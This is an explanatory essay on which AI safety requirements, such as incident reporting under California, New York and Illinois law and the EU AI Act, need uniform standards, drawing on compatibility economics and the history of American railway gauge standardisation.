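# Which AI safety requirements need a single uniform standard and which can vary

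## The safety requirements and the ways they differ between jurisdictions

AI safety requirements are duties that laws, official codes and government frameworks place on companies that develop or deploy AI systems. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, document how it built the model, label the model's output as AI-generated, or report serious incidents to the authorities. Governments have mostly written these duties separately, and the versions differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours.

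A difference like this between jurisdictions' versions of the same requirement is a divergence. This one is deliberate. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day limit, and legislators bargained it down to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A divergence is not necessarily harmful, and this one is fairly mild because a company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. But if two authorities prescribe different tests for the same danger, the developer has to run both, and the results are hard to compare.

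### The main rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models near the limit of current capability, and identifies them by the amount of computation used to train them. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents.

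New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Apart from the shorter deadline, its main addition is a more detailed framework.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the other two states' laws. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to comply with its framework duty and its most distinctive provision, a yearly audit by an independent third party. All three laws had been enacted when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed them in late October. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state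 laws* (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft in the US House that would let federal law displace state AI laws for three years, which makes the future of all three less certain.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader, with rules for many kinds of AI system. It requires risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models. One way for developers to comply is to follow the Code of Practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission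 can now fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In July 2026, the EU changed the AI Act's dates by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. One affected provision, Article 50(2), requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. It has applied to systems new to the market since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Obligations for one large group of "high-risk" systems, listed in Annex III, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

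China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that software can read.

### The five parts of a requirement

Lawmakers can settle five parts of an incident reporting requirement separately, so two states can match on some parts and differ on others. The format is the form and content of what the developer hands over. The method is how the developer produces it, such as which test it runs or how it investigates. The trigger is the event or threshold that makes the duty apply. Strictness is how much the duty demands, including how quickly the developer must act, and the penalty for a breach. The last part is the authority that receives the result.

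The table applies this split to critical safety incidents in the three states. It draws on SB 53; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that carried New York's final text; and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted.

| Part | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short plain statement, whether internal use was involved | The same four items | The same four items on the state's form; the statute makes the first three compulsory |
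| Method | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A finding that one has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Strictness | 15 days; penalty up to $1 million per violation | 72 hours; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 72 hours; same penalties as New York |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

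The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and a developer could use nearly the same text in all the reports. Although some of their other deadlines differ, all three states set a 24-hour limit for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states also differ in when the reporting period starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts when a company has good grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, but in California it arguably starts only when the company confirms the incident. If a company had good grounds on a Monday and confirmed the incident on the Friday, a report made that Friday would already be late in New York and Illinois, while California's 15 days would arguably have just begun. A company that wants one procedure for all three states therefore has to use the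 earlier starting point as well as the shorter deadline.

A developer that meets the strictest version of the reporting requirement still has to report to each authority separately. A report filed through the [online portal of California's emergency office] counts only in California, so a developer covered by all three laws has to notify four bodies about one event.

 The repetition costs little while the contents match, and more once they do not.

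None of the three states regulates how companies investigate incidents. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because signatories' incident reports must include a root cause analysis and describe the chain of events, which a company cannot do without a fairly thorough investigation.

### How two jurisdictions' rules can relate

A standard is uniform when every jurisdiction uses the same specification unchanged. The three states' definitions of a critical safety incident come close to this, though any of the legislatures could amend its version next year.

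Jurisdictions can also share a common core of minimum requirements and add their own. The three statutes do this for frontier AI frameworks. They list the same ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and risks from internal use. New York also requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and Illinois adds the audit. A company can write one document on the ten topics and add to it where a state requires more.

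An adapter translates between two sets of rules without changing either. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built one for their voluntary frameworks, AI Verify and the AI Risk Management Framework. Their adapter is a crosswalk, a list of corresponding items in the two frameworks. A company that has worked through one framework can use the crosswalk to see how much of the other it has already covered, but neither authority is obliged to accept work done under the other's framework.

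Mutual recognition provides that acceptance, with one authority treating compliance or test results established under another's rules as sufficient for its own. The state laws contain a one-way version. California's emergency office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule, and does follow it, also complies with California's reporting duty. New York has the same option but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois directs its agency to designate such rules, but only if they also require independent audits. These clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to New York or to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy the duty in Illinois.

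Finally, rules can be unconnected, so that a company complies with each from scratch. Another article in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's business school, uses the phrase "benign fragmentation" for a world where countries regulate AI separately and companies still operate across borders. According to the article, this should work when compliance costs are modest and economies of scale matter little. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) recommends harmonisation because divergence between the EU, the US and China raises compliance costs and leaves companies unsure of their liability. The two positions are compatible, since the ProMarket article's conclusion depends on compliance costs being low, which *When AI Rules Diverge* disputes.

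One requirement can involve several of these relations at once. For incident reports, the three states use the same definition and nearly the same format, but their authorities are unconnected, so it makes little sense to ask whether incident reporting as a whole is harmonised.

### A comparison of eleven rulebooks

Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini of the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, have tried to measure systematically how AI rules differ between jurisdictions. In ProMarket, they report comparing 11 AI rulebooks. The rulebooks come from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States (Fritz and Giardini, 2024, *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*).

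The team read each text paragraph by paragraph and labelled every provision using a single list of regulatory requirements. The common list matters because legal systems often have different names for the same duty. They then assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five AI principles: inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and 47 governments have endorsed its principles, so the comparison shows how much rules differ between governments with the same stated aims.

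AI safety requirements differ between jurisdictions in three ways. First, governments give different weight to principles such as accountability and fairness. Over 40% of the EU's requirements serve accountability and 15% serve fairness, while more than 30% of China's serve fairness. Second, governments choose different requirements to serve the same principle. For fairness, both China and the EU impose non-discrimination and data protection duties, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. Third, when governments choose the same requirement, its details differ. China's non-discrimination rules require providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices, such as social scoring, and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against bias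 in training data.

The ProMarket article reports 70 requirements, while the fuller version of the study, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), reports 74. *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) reports 744 applications of these requirements across the seven jurisdictions. Only three requirements appear in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appear in just one or two.

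These figures describe the rules of mid-2024, before any of the three state laws existed. They also count binding and voluntary texts together. A note in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) lists the American entries as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's framework, and an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The Blueprint and the NIST framework are not binding on companies. A divergence between a binding Chinese regulation and a voluntary American framework adds to the count, but a company can resolve it by following the Chinese rule.

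A more basic limit is that the number of differences is a poor guide to their cost. A requirement that exists in only one country counts as strong divergence, yet it may mean one extra form for companies that operate there. Companies could spend more on a requirement that all seven jurisdictions share, which counts as agreement, if each jurisdiction prescribes its own way of meeting it. The totals also depend on how narrowly the researchers defined their categories, because a longer list of narrower requirements would produce more differences from the same texts.

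Fritz and Giardini expect divergence to make companies withdraw from some markets, with small firms suffering most and innovation and competition declining as a result. They cite a few cases: Meta delayed AI tools in the EU, OpenAI left China in 2024, and Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store and held its own AI back from Europe over antitrust rules. These cases are weak support. Meta and Apple both launched their AI in the EU in the spring of 2025. A company that stays out of a market because the rules there are strict is also reacting to the strictness rather than the divergence, and might object just as much if every other country adopted the same rules.

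Their argument about incident reports is better, because they explain how differences between rules cause harm. Notification duties differ in deadline, content and recipient, and AI laws add them on top of existing duties under cybersecurity and data protection law. A company in the middle of an incident then spends effort on several notices when it should be limiting the damage, which defeats the purpose of the duty. Even so, they consider a single global AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable. They recommend ways to connect different rules, such as the crosswalk between Singapore and NIST.

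## How to tell whether a difference is costly

A difference between rulebooks is worth removing if people gain more from having matching rules than they give up to make them match. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1980s for products such as telephones and computers.

### The value of compatibility

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful as more people use them. The telephone is the simplest example, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. The effect is indirect for personal computers, because programmers write more software for a kind of computer that more people own. Similarly, a common brand of car has more mechanics who can repair it.

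The relevant measure is the number of people who use products that work together, a group Katz and Shapiro call the network. If two telephone companies connect their lines, a customer of either can call the customers of both.

Safety requirements can have the same property. An authority learns more from an incident report if it can compare the report with others from elsewhere, because a fault in a model may look like a one-off until several authorities have seen it. If many jurisdictions require the same test, someone has a reason to build good software for running it, and companies can choose from more auditors who know it. Other parts of a requirement have little or no network effect. For example, New York's fines would deter companies from breaking New York's law just as well if Illinois charged a different amount.

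In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of people the buyer expects on its network, and v(y) is the extra value they add. The extra value grows with the network, though each new user adds less than the one before. If two firms sell incompatible products that are otherwise equally good, the firm with the larger network can charge more, by the difference in v(y). If the larger network adds $50 and the smaller one $20, that difference is $30. If the firms make their products compatible, buyers of both get the same combined network, worth perhaps $60, and the price gap disappears.

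Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes when it costs more than it is worth. Firms as a group also have too little reason to make their products compatible, since part of the gain goes to buyers.

A large jurisdiction is in a similar position to a large firm. Most developers will follow the EU's rules to keep access to its market, so the EU has less to gain from adopting someone else's format than a small country does. But unlike a buyer choosing between products, a developer covered by both California's and New York's laws must follow both. A market can therefore settle on one product without anyone planning it, while laws converge only if lawmakers copy each other or negotiate.

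### Two regulators and one format

Suppose two regulators each need a format for incident reports. Each gains 3 from using its own format, which suits its staff and its other laws. Each also gains B if both use the same format, because they can then pool their reports. If they keep separate formats, each gets 3, for a total of 6. If they share a format, the regulator whose format they choose gets 3 + B and the other gets B, for a total of 3 + 2B. Sharing therefore gives the higher total when B is greater than 1.5.

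| Gain from sharing (B) | Regulator that keeps its format | Regulator that gives way | Total if they share | Total if they diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When B is 5, even the regulator that gives way does better than it would alone. The two may disagree about whose format to use, but either one is better than having separate formats. When B is 1, a uniform format would leave the regulators worse off in total, so the difference is worth keeping.

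When B = 2, sharing is better overall, but the regulator that gives way gets 2 instead of 3 and will refuse unless the other compensates it. The other regulator gains 2, so it can make up the loss of 1, perhaps by giving way on another part of the requirement. More generally, sharing raises the total whenever B is above 1.5, but a regulator will give up its own format without compensation only when B is above 3. Between those values, a useful standard can fail even though both regulators fully understand the problem.

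Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, use a game of this kind to explain disputes over technical standards. When neither side cares much whose technology becomes the standard, almost any way of coordinating will do. As the private stakes grow, each side pushes harder for its own technology. Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways the parties can still end up with compatible products. Users' separate choices may settle on one standard, the parties may negotiate in a standards organisation, or everyone may follow a leader, as New York did when it took most of its law from California. Failing that, people can use converters or adopt several incompatible systems at once, as a developer does when it reports the same incident to four bodies.

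The numbers in the example cover only the regulators. Suppose B is 1, but a shared format would also save developers 2 in paperwork. Sharing is now worth 7 in total and divergence 6, yet the two regulators together would still lose 1 by sharing. Katz and Shapiro found the same problem with firms and their buyers. Developers therefore have a fair claim to be heard when authorities design their forms, although developers also have an interest in exaggerating their paperwork costs.

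Existing systems change the calculation again. Suppose B is 5 and the regulator that gives way must spend 4 on replacing its database and retraining its staff. Sharing still yields a combined 9, compared with 6 without it, but that regulator ends up with 1 instead of 3. This is a switching cost, like the cost of relaying a railway that already runs on a different gauge. Agreeing is therefore cheapest before anyone has built a system.

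Early agreement also carries the risk that everyone agrees on the wrong thing. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available. They found that this cannot happen if all firms want the same thing and know it, because the first firm to switch can count on the rest to follow. But if firms are unsure what the others want, there may be what they call "excess inertia", where each firm waits for another to switch first and all of them stay with the worse standard.

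Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. As Farrell and Simcoe recount, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the evidence for that case and argue that markets will typically find the best available technology when the benefits of changing exceed the costs. Farrell and Simcoe think the question is hard to settle because nobody can randomly assign early leads to good and bad technologies and observe the results. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about markets, their argument is less reassuring about law, because a company has to use the test that a statute names until the legislature changes it, even if a better one exists.

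### What adapters can and cannot do

Regulators can also keep their own formats and build an adapter between them. In the example, a perfect adapter that cost nothing would give each regulator 3 + B, or 16 in total at B = 5, compared with 13 for a shared format. The advantage over sharing is 3 for any value of B, because neither regulator gives up its own format. An adapter is therefore the best choice if it costs less than 3 and less than the 2B it adds.

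The work of translating between formats depends heavily on how many there are. Ten formats need 45 mappings if each pair has its own (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but only ten if each format maps to one shared format. Separate pairs also take more maintenance, since an authority that revises its form puts nine mappings out of date instead of one. An eleventh format adds ten mappings under the first arrangement and one under the second. With three formats, both arrangements take three mappings, so a shared format starts to save work only at the fourth. Singapore and NIST could reasonably build their crosswalk as a pair. If forty governments want to exchange incident reports, they would do better to agree on a common exchange format, which each could still translate into its own form at home.

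Converting reports from one format to another cannot resolve every difference, because it cannot supply information that nobody collected. If an Illinois report omits whether an incident involved internal use of a model, as the state's statute allows, California's analysts cannot recover that information. Differences in test methods are even harder to reconcile. Celsius converts exactly to Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but two safety tests that use different tasks may measure different abilities, in which case no formula can convert one score into the other.

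How quickly a mapping can be done also matters. A mapping that takes an official a week is good enough for annual statistics, but it is of little use if the official needs to know today whether a fault reported abroad affects a model running in local hospitals.

### Good reasons to differ

The two-regulator example assumes that each regulator values its own format. Sometimes this is only habit, but sometimes the regulator has better reasons. The economist Wallace Oates gave the classic account of those reasons in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem concerns public services whose benefits stay within one area. If a central government cannot provide such a service more cheaply, letting each area choose its own level is at least as efficient as giving every area the same level, and more efficient when the areas want different amounts. For example, if one town wants two police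 patrols a night and another wants six, a uniform level of four gives the first town more than it wants and the second town less.

The theorem assumes that one area's choice does not affect its neighbours and that uniform provision saves no money. A rule about how a city office explains an automated decision to residents comes fairly close to meeting the first assumption, but a rule about protecting the weights of a dangerous model does not, because thieves could use the weights anywhere.

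The trade lawyer Alan Sykes reached a similar view of product rules in *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets* (1999). Countries differ in income and in how much risk they will accept, so a single rule will suit some of them badly. He generally preferred to let governments pursue their own regulatory aims, under trade rules that stop them from obstructing foreign goods more than those aims require.

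Variety can be useful in technology too. Farrell and Simcoe write that Bluetooth's designers intended it for home networking, but people came to use Wi-Fi for that and Bluetooth for headsets and keyboards. Digital images come in many formats because some preserve more detail and others make smaller files. Network effects in these cases are weak compared with the demand for variety, so nobody would gain much from requiring a single standard.

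In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examines what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should share with their counterparts abroad. She favours sharing standards for estimating risks, since experts everywhere can argue about the likelihood of an event from the same evidence. She suggests that how much risk to accept is a political decision that each jurisdiction may rightly want to make for itself, so two countries could use the same method and still set different limits.

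Thurnherr also sees drawbacks in sharing too much. If every institute relies on the same research, nobody checks it independently, and a strategy that many institutes have adopted is hard to correct. Sharing detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities is also risky, because a leak could help people misuse the model. That makes a fully specified common test less attractive than common testing principles, at least for the most sensitive subjects.

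### Which AI issues need international action

The best-known attempt to sort AI issues in this way comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compare nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to act together. The factors are:

- cross-border externalities, where one country's AI activity harms or benefits people in another;
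- regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to places with weaker rules;
- uneven governance capacity, where some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate;
- interoperability, meaning how well systems and rules work together across borders.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from internationalisation in five areas: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (showing where content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They rate the benefits as lower or mixed for data privacy, training data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

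The low rating for bias is plausible, given how differently China and the EU define the discrimination they want to prevent. A high rating is harder to interpret, because internationalising a policy area doesn't necessarily make its rules uniform. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the research, refers mostly to "coordination" and only once to "unified governance". It recommends national rules or "less internationalisation" for the four lower-rated areas, which suggests that internationalisation is a matter of degree.

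The four factors also call for different remedies. If a model released in one country can do damage in another, both countries need adequate safeguards, but the safeguards need not be identical. Arbitrage is a reason for a minimum level of strictness, which countries can exceed without undermining it. A government without expertise needs training or access to another government's test results. Only interoperability directly favours a single specification, and even then an adapter may be cheaper. So a strong rating for incident monitoring supports some kind of international action, but it does not establish whether California and New York need the same deadline.

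These are also ratings of benefits, and drawbacks can outweigh even a large benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists the same four reasons for coordination along with its drawbacks. Coordination limits national sovereignty and can require long negotiations between countries with different priorities. It leaves governments less room to adapt rules to their own economies and institutions. It also reduces experimentation. If every state starts with the same deadline for incident reports, researchers lose the chance to compare reports under different deadlines and see whether a shorter one produces earlier warnings or just thinner reports.

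The case for uniformity is strongest where differing requirements make developers repeat work. *Position* (2026), which calls for technical standards like those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of an AI system that counts as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another. Its developer faces uncertainty and repeated assessments of the same product. *Position* also warns that common standards can entrench large companies if small firms, or firms in poorer countries, cannot afford to meet them. Fritz and Giardini expect divergence to hurt small firms most, but a uniform standard helps those firms only if it is cheap to follow. If large developers wrote the standard to suit their own compliance departments, small firms could be worse off than under several simpler rules.

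### One rulebook and one institution

Uniform rules and a global regulator are separate proposals, though people sometimes treat them as the same. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is about centralisation, meaning putting the oversight of AI issues under a single global institution. Such an institution could accept different national rules, as an authority does when it practises mutual recognition. The three American states also define a critical safety incident in the same words without a common regulator.

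Some of the history that Cihon and colleagues gather is still relevant to uniform rules. In favour of centralisation, they cite hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged their use as a replacement for older chemicals, which worked against climate policy. No body had the authority to settle the conflict between the two aims, and countries took decades to agree on an amendment. Separate institutions also cost more to attend, which tends to exclude poorer countries and civil society groups.

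One argument against centralisation is that negotiations slow down as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. The two rounds also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but a global AI standard would face the same difficulty while the technology kept changing. Wide participation can also weaken the terms. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

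Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad structure could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist, and it has. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate current efforts, and expects networks of governments and organisations to keep doing most of the work. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours a distributed approach. For now, then, a uniform AI standard would depend on authorities choosing to adopt it, and each will ask what it gets in return, like the regulators in the example.

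### Five questions to ask of each part

These works deal with products, whole policy areas or institutions, but lawmakers have to decide about single parts of a requirement, such as a format or a deadline. The five questions below apply the works' reasoning to those parts. They are a synthesis, and none of the works lists them.

1. Does anyone need to combine or compare results from different jurisdictions? If so, matching formats or methods may be worth a good deal. If nobody does, B is close to zero, and a uniform standard mostly takes away what each place gains from its own version.

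2. Can an adapter do the work cheaply, even in an emergency? If it can, each jurisdiction may as well keep its own version. The answer depends on how many versions there are, whether they record the same information, and how quickly someone needs the result.

3. Does a weak rule in one place harm people elsewhere? The harm may come directly, as when thieves steal a poorly protected model and use it abroad, or through companies moving to the weaker jurisdiction. Either is a reason for a common minimum. Neither is a reason to stop a jurisdiction from being stricter.

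4. Do places have good reasons to differ? Different legal systems and different attitudes to risk can justify different rules. A difference that exists only because two legislatures drafted their laws separately has little to protect it beyond the cost of changing it.

5. Do experts know enough to fix a standard? A standard for writing dates can safely last for decades. A mandatory test for an ability that researchers barely know how to measure may be out of date within a year, and by then companies and authorities will have built their procedures around it.

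The answers will sometimes conflict. If a weak rule harms others but places also have good reasons to differ, a common minimum that allows stricter rules meets both concerns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, similarly argues that coordination requires governments to look for gaps between their rules, but not to regulate identically everywhere.

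The decision is harder when people need to compare results but nobody yet knows the best way to produce them. Authorities can then agree on what testers must record, such as the model version and test conditions, and leave the choice of test open. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, similarly proposes common incident categories, event records that different systems can read, and evaluation methods that are compatible but not necessarily the same. If authorities need to fix a method early, they can give it an expiry date. Cihon and colleagues mention such sunset clauses, along with periodic renegotiation, as ways to keep an international agreement open to reform. Companies would still face switching costs, but they would know in advance when to expect them.

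## Railway gauges and fire-hose couplings

Two American cases show how much switching costs and adapters matter. In 1886, railroads across the South narrowed about 13,000 miles of track in two days so that trains could run through to the rest of the country. In 1905, after a fire destroyed Baltimore's business district, a national committee set standard sizes for fire-hose couplings. A century later, most large American cities had still not fully adopted them.

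### The gauges before 1886

A railway's gauge is the distance between its two rails, and a train built for one gauge cannot normally run on another. Early American companies built lines to serve a single city or region. Few expected the lines to connect, so each company's chief engineer chose the gauge. Horatio Allen, engineer of the Charleston & Hamburg in South Carolina, insisted on a 5-foot gauge instead of the English 4 feet 8½ inches, and nearby states copied him, according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*.

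Some engineers chose wide gauges because they expected more speed and stability. Other gauges were chosen almost by accident. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) recounts that the promoters of an early Ohio railroad bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle. They built their track to fit the locomotive, which brought a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches to Ohio.

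By the 1860s, North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Puffert calculates that between 1855 and 1865 a train could reach, on average, 17 or 18% of the continent's network without meeting a change of gauge. In 1890 it could reach 90%.

*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how railroads coped in the meantime. In the 1850s, workers unloaded freight at each break of gauge and reloaded it onto another train, which took a full day. By the 1870s, the most common method was bogie exchange. A steam hoist lifted each car off its bogies, the wheeled frames underneath, and workers rolled in a set of the other gauge. One car took only a few minutes, but a whole train took much longer and might have to wait its turn. The railroads also had to keep yards full of spare bogies. A car on mismatched bogies damaged the track, had to travel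 slowly and could tip over on curves.

This adapter was expensive to use. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, a Southern railroad, spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885, equal to 21% of its net income. The year before, it had spent almost as much and earned only $9,210. Those sums leave out losses from delays and from customers who sent their freight another way.

### How the South changed its track

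By the early 1880s, most of the country used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but about 70% of Southern mileage did not. A Southern railroad had little to gain by converting alone. If a line on the region's northern edge converted, the break in gauge moved to where that line met the next one. An interior line that converted alone would create a second break. Each railroad had a reason to wait for the others, as in Farrell and Saloner's account of excess inertia.

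The railroads could already coordinate through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel they had formed with the region's steamship companies in 1875, after a series of price wars, to keep freight rates up. At its convention in July 1885, the member railroads decided to convert their tracks in 1886. In February 1886 they settled on the dates, 31 May and 1 June, and on a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches. This matched the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to use both.

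The cartel also gave the railroads a way to recover their costs. Gross argues that price competition would have forced them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving nothing to pay for the work.

The South may not have needed a cartel to convert. Gross accepts that the region might have converted eventually without one, and two large lines, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, had already converted on their own. Railroads elsewhere found other ways to share the costs and gains. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001) describes two American railroads that in 1866 paid a Canadian line between them to lay a third rail at their gauge. Three years later, the Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on routes across Ohio and converted them to a narrower gauge.

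The engineer C. H. Hudson described the Southern conversion in a paper that Scientific American printed in 1887. His company first tried its method on about 100 miles of lightly used line in April, and managers from its other divisions came to watch and help. Before the main conversion, workers pulled out some of the spikes holding one rail and drove new ones where the rail would go, 3 inches closer to the other rail. Gangs of about 25 men then converted a few miles each, starting at 3:30 in the morning. Hudson's company had passenger trains running again by 10 or 11 o'clock, although freight across the South stopped for about three days. Some railroads offered prizes to the gangs that finished first, which Hudson thought unwise because the men tended to pull too many spikes beforehand and put back too few.

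Hudson estimated the total cost at about $1.33 million, not counting new locomotives that railroads bought because the old ones were not worth altering. Labour on the day of the change cost only about $140,000. Almost half the total went on equipment, including work on about 1,800 locomotives and 45,000 cars. Hudson assumed 14,500 miles of track, probably because he included sidings. Gross, who counted 13,000 miles from an annual directory of railroads, puts the cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in 2019 money.

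This was a good investment for at least one railroad. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent about 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years.

### Who gained from the conversion

Gross used the cartel's records to measure how the gauge change affected freight. The records cover 52 routes from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore to places in Georgia and Alabama, for three years before the change and four years after. On each route, customers could send goods all the way by rail, or by steamship to a Southern port and then by rail. The steamships bypassed the breaks of gauge, so Gross could compare the two kinds of traffic before and after the change.

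Gross also compared short routes with long ones. A break of gauge cost the same over any distance, so it made up more of the cost of a short journey. If the conversion mattered, railroads should have gained most on short routes, and they did. On the shortest quarter of routes, their share of freight rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23% to 19%, which could be chance. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, Gross estimates that rail freight rose by 50% and steamship freight fell by 30%. The effect faded out at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

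Steamships are an imperfect comparison because they lost some of the freight that the railroads gained, so the gap between the two exaggerates how much rail traffic grew. To deal with this, Gross separately analyzed market shares and found much the same pattern.

More surprisingly, total freight grew no faster on the short routes, where conversion had made the most difference, than on the long ones. The railroads seem to have taken business from the ships without increasing the total amount shipped, although this comparison would miss an increase that was the same on every route. Gross also compared the cartel's rates for 13 classes of goods on 36 of the routes in March 1886 with those in July 1887. Almost all were the same, and the few that had changed had gone up.

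The cartel is Gross's main explanation. It charged one rate on each route, whether the goods went by rail or by sea. The conversion had saved nothing for steamship companies or interior railroads, so they had little reason to accept a lower rate. The rate committee had to agree unanimously and usually deadlocked. In Gross's model, even a cartel that could change its prices freely would pass on only a quarter of the saving. If ending a break of gauge saved $1 a ton, the price would fall by 25 cents, which might not be worth a fight among the members.

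Other explanations are possible. Four years may have been too short for Southern merchants to expand their trade, or customers may have cared more about how to send goods than whether to send them. But the cartel explains the unchanged prices better than either of these would.

Investors expected the railroads to profit. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which connected the South to other regions, had gained 17 percentage points more than the movement of other railroad shares would predict. Gross found no such rise for railroads in the interior. A common standard can therefore save a lot of money without passing any of it on to customers, and regulators who expect a standard to help small firms or the public should check who will keep the savings.

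### Why Australia took longer

Australia also had three main gauges, and kept them for much longer. In 1899, Victoria and South Australia used 5 feet 3 inches, New South Wales used 4 feet 8½ inches, and Queensland used 3 feet 6 inches. The authorities did not want to change them, according to the railway blogger Roger Farnworth.

Puffert calls the Australian case "an example of institutional failure". In his account, gauge differences tend to disappear when the companies or governments that would benefit can share the cost of removing them. American railroads did this through mergers, leases, payments and the Southern cartel. In Australia, separate colonial, and later state, governments ran the main railways, and each had its own budget to protect.

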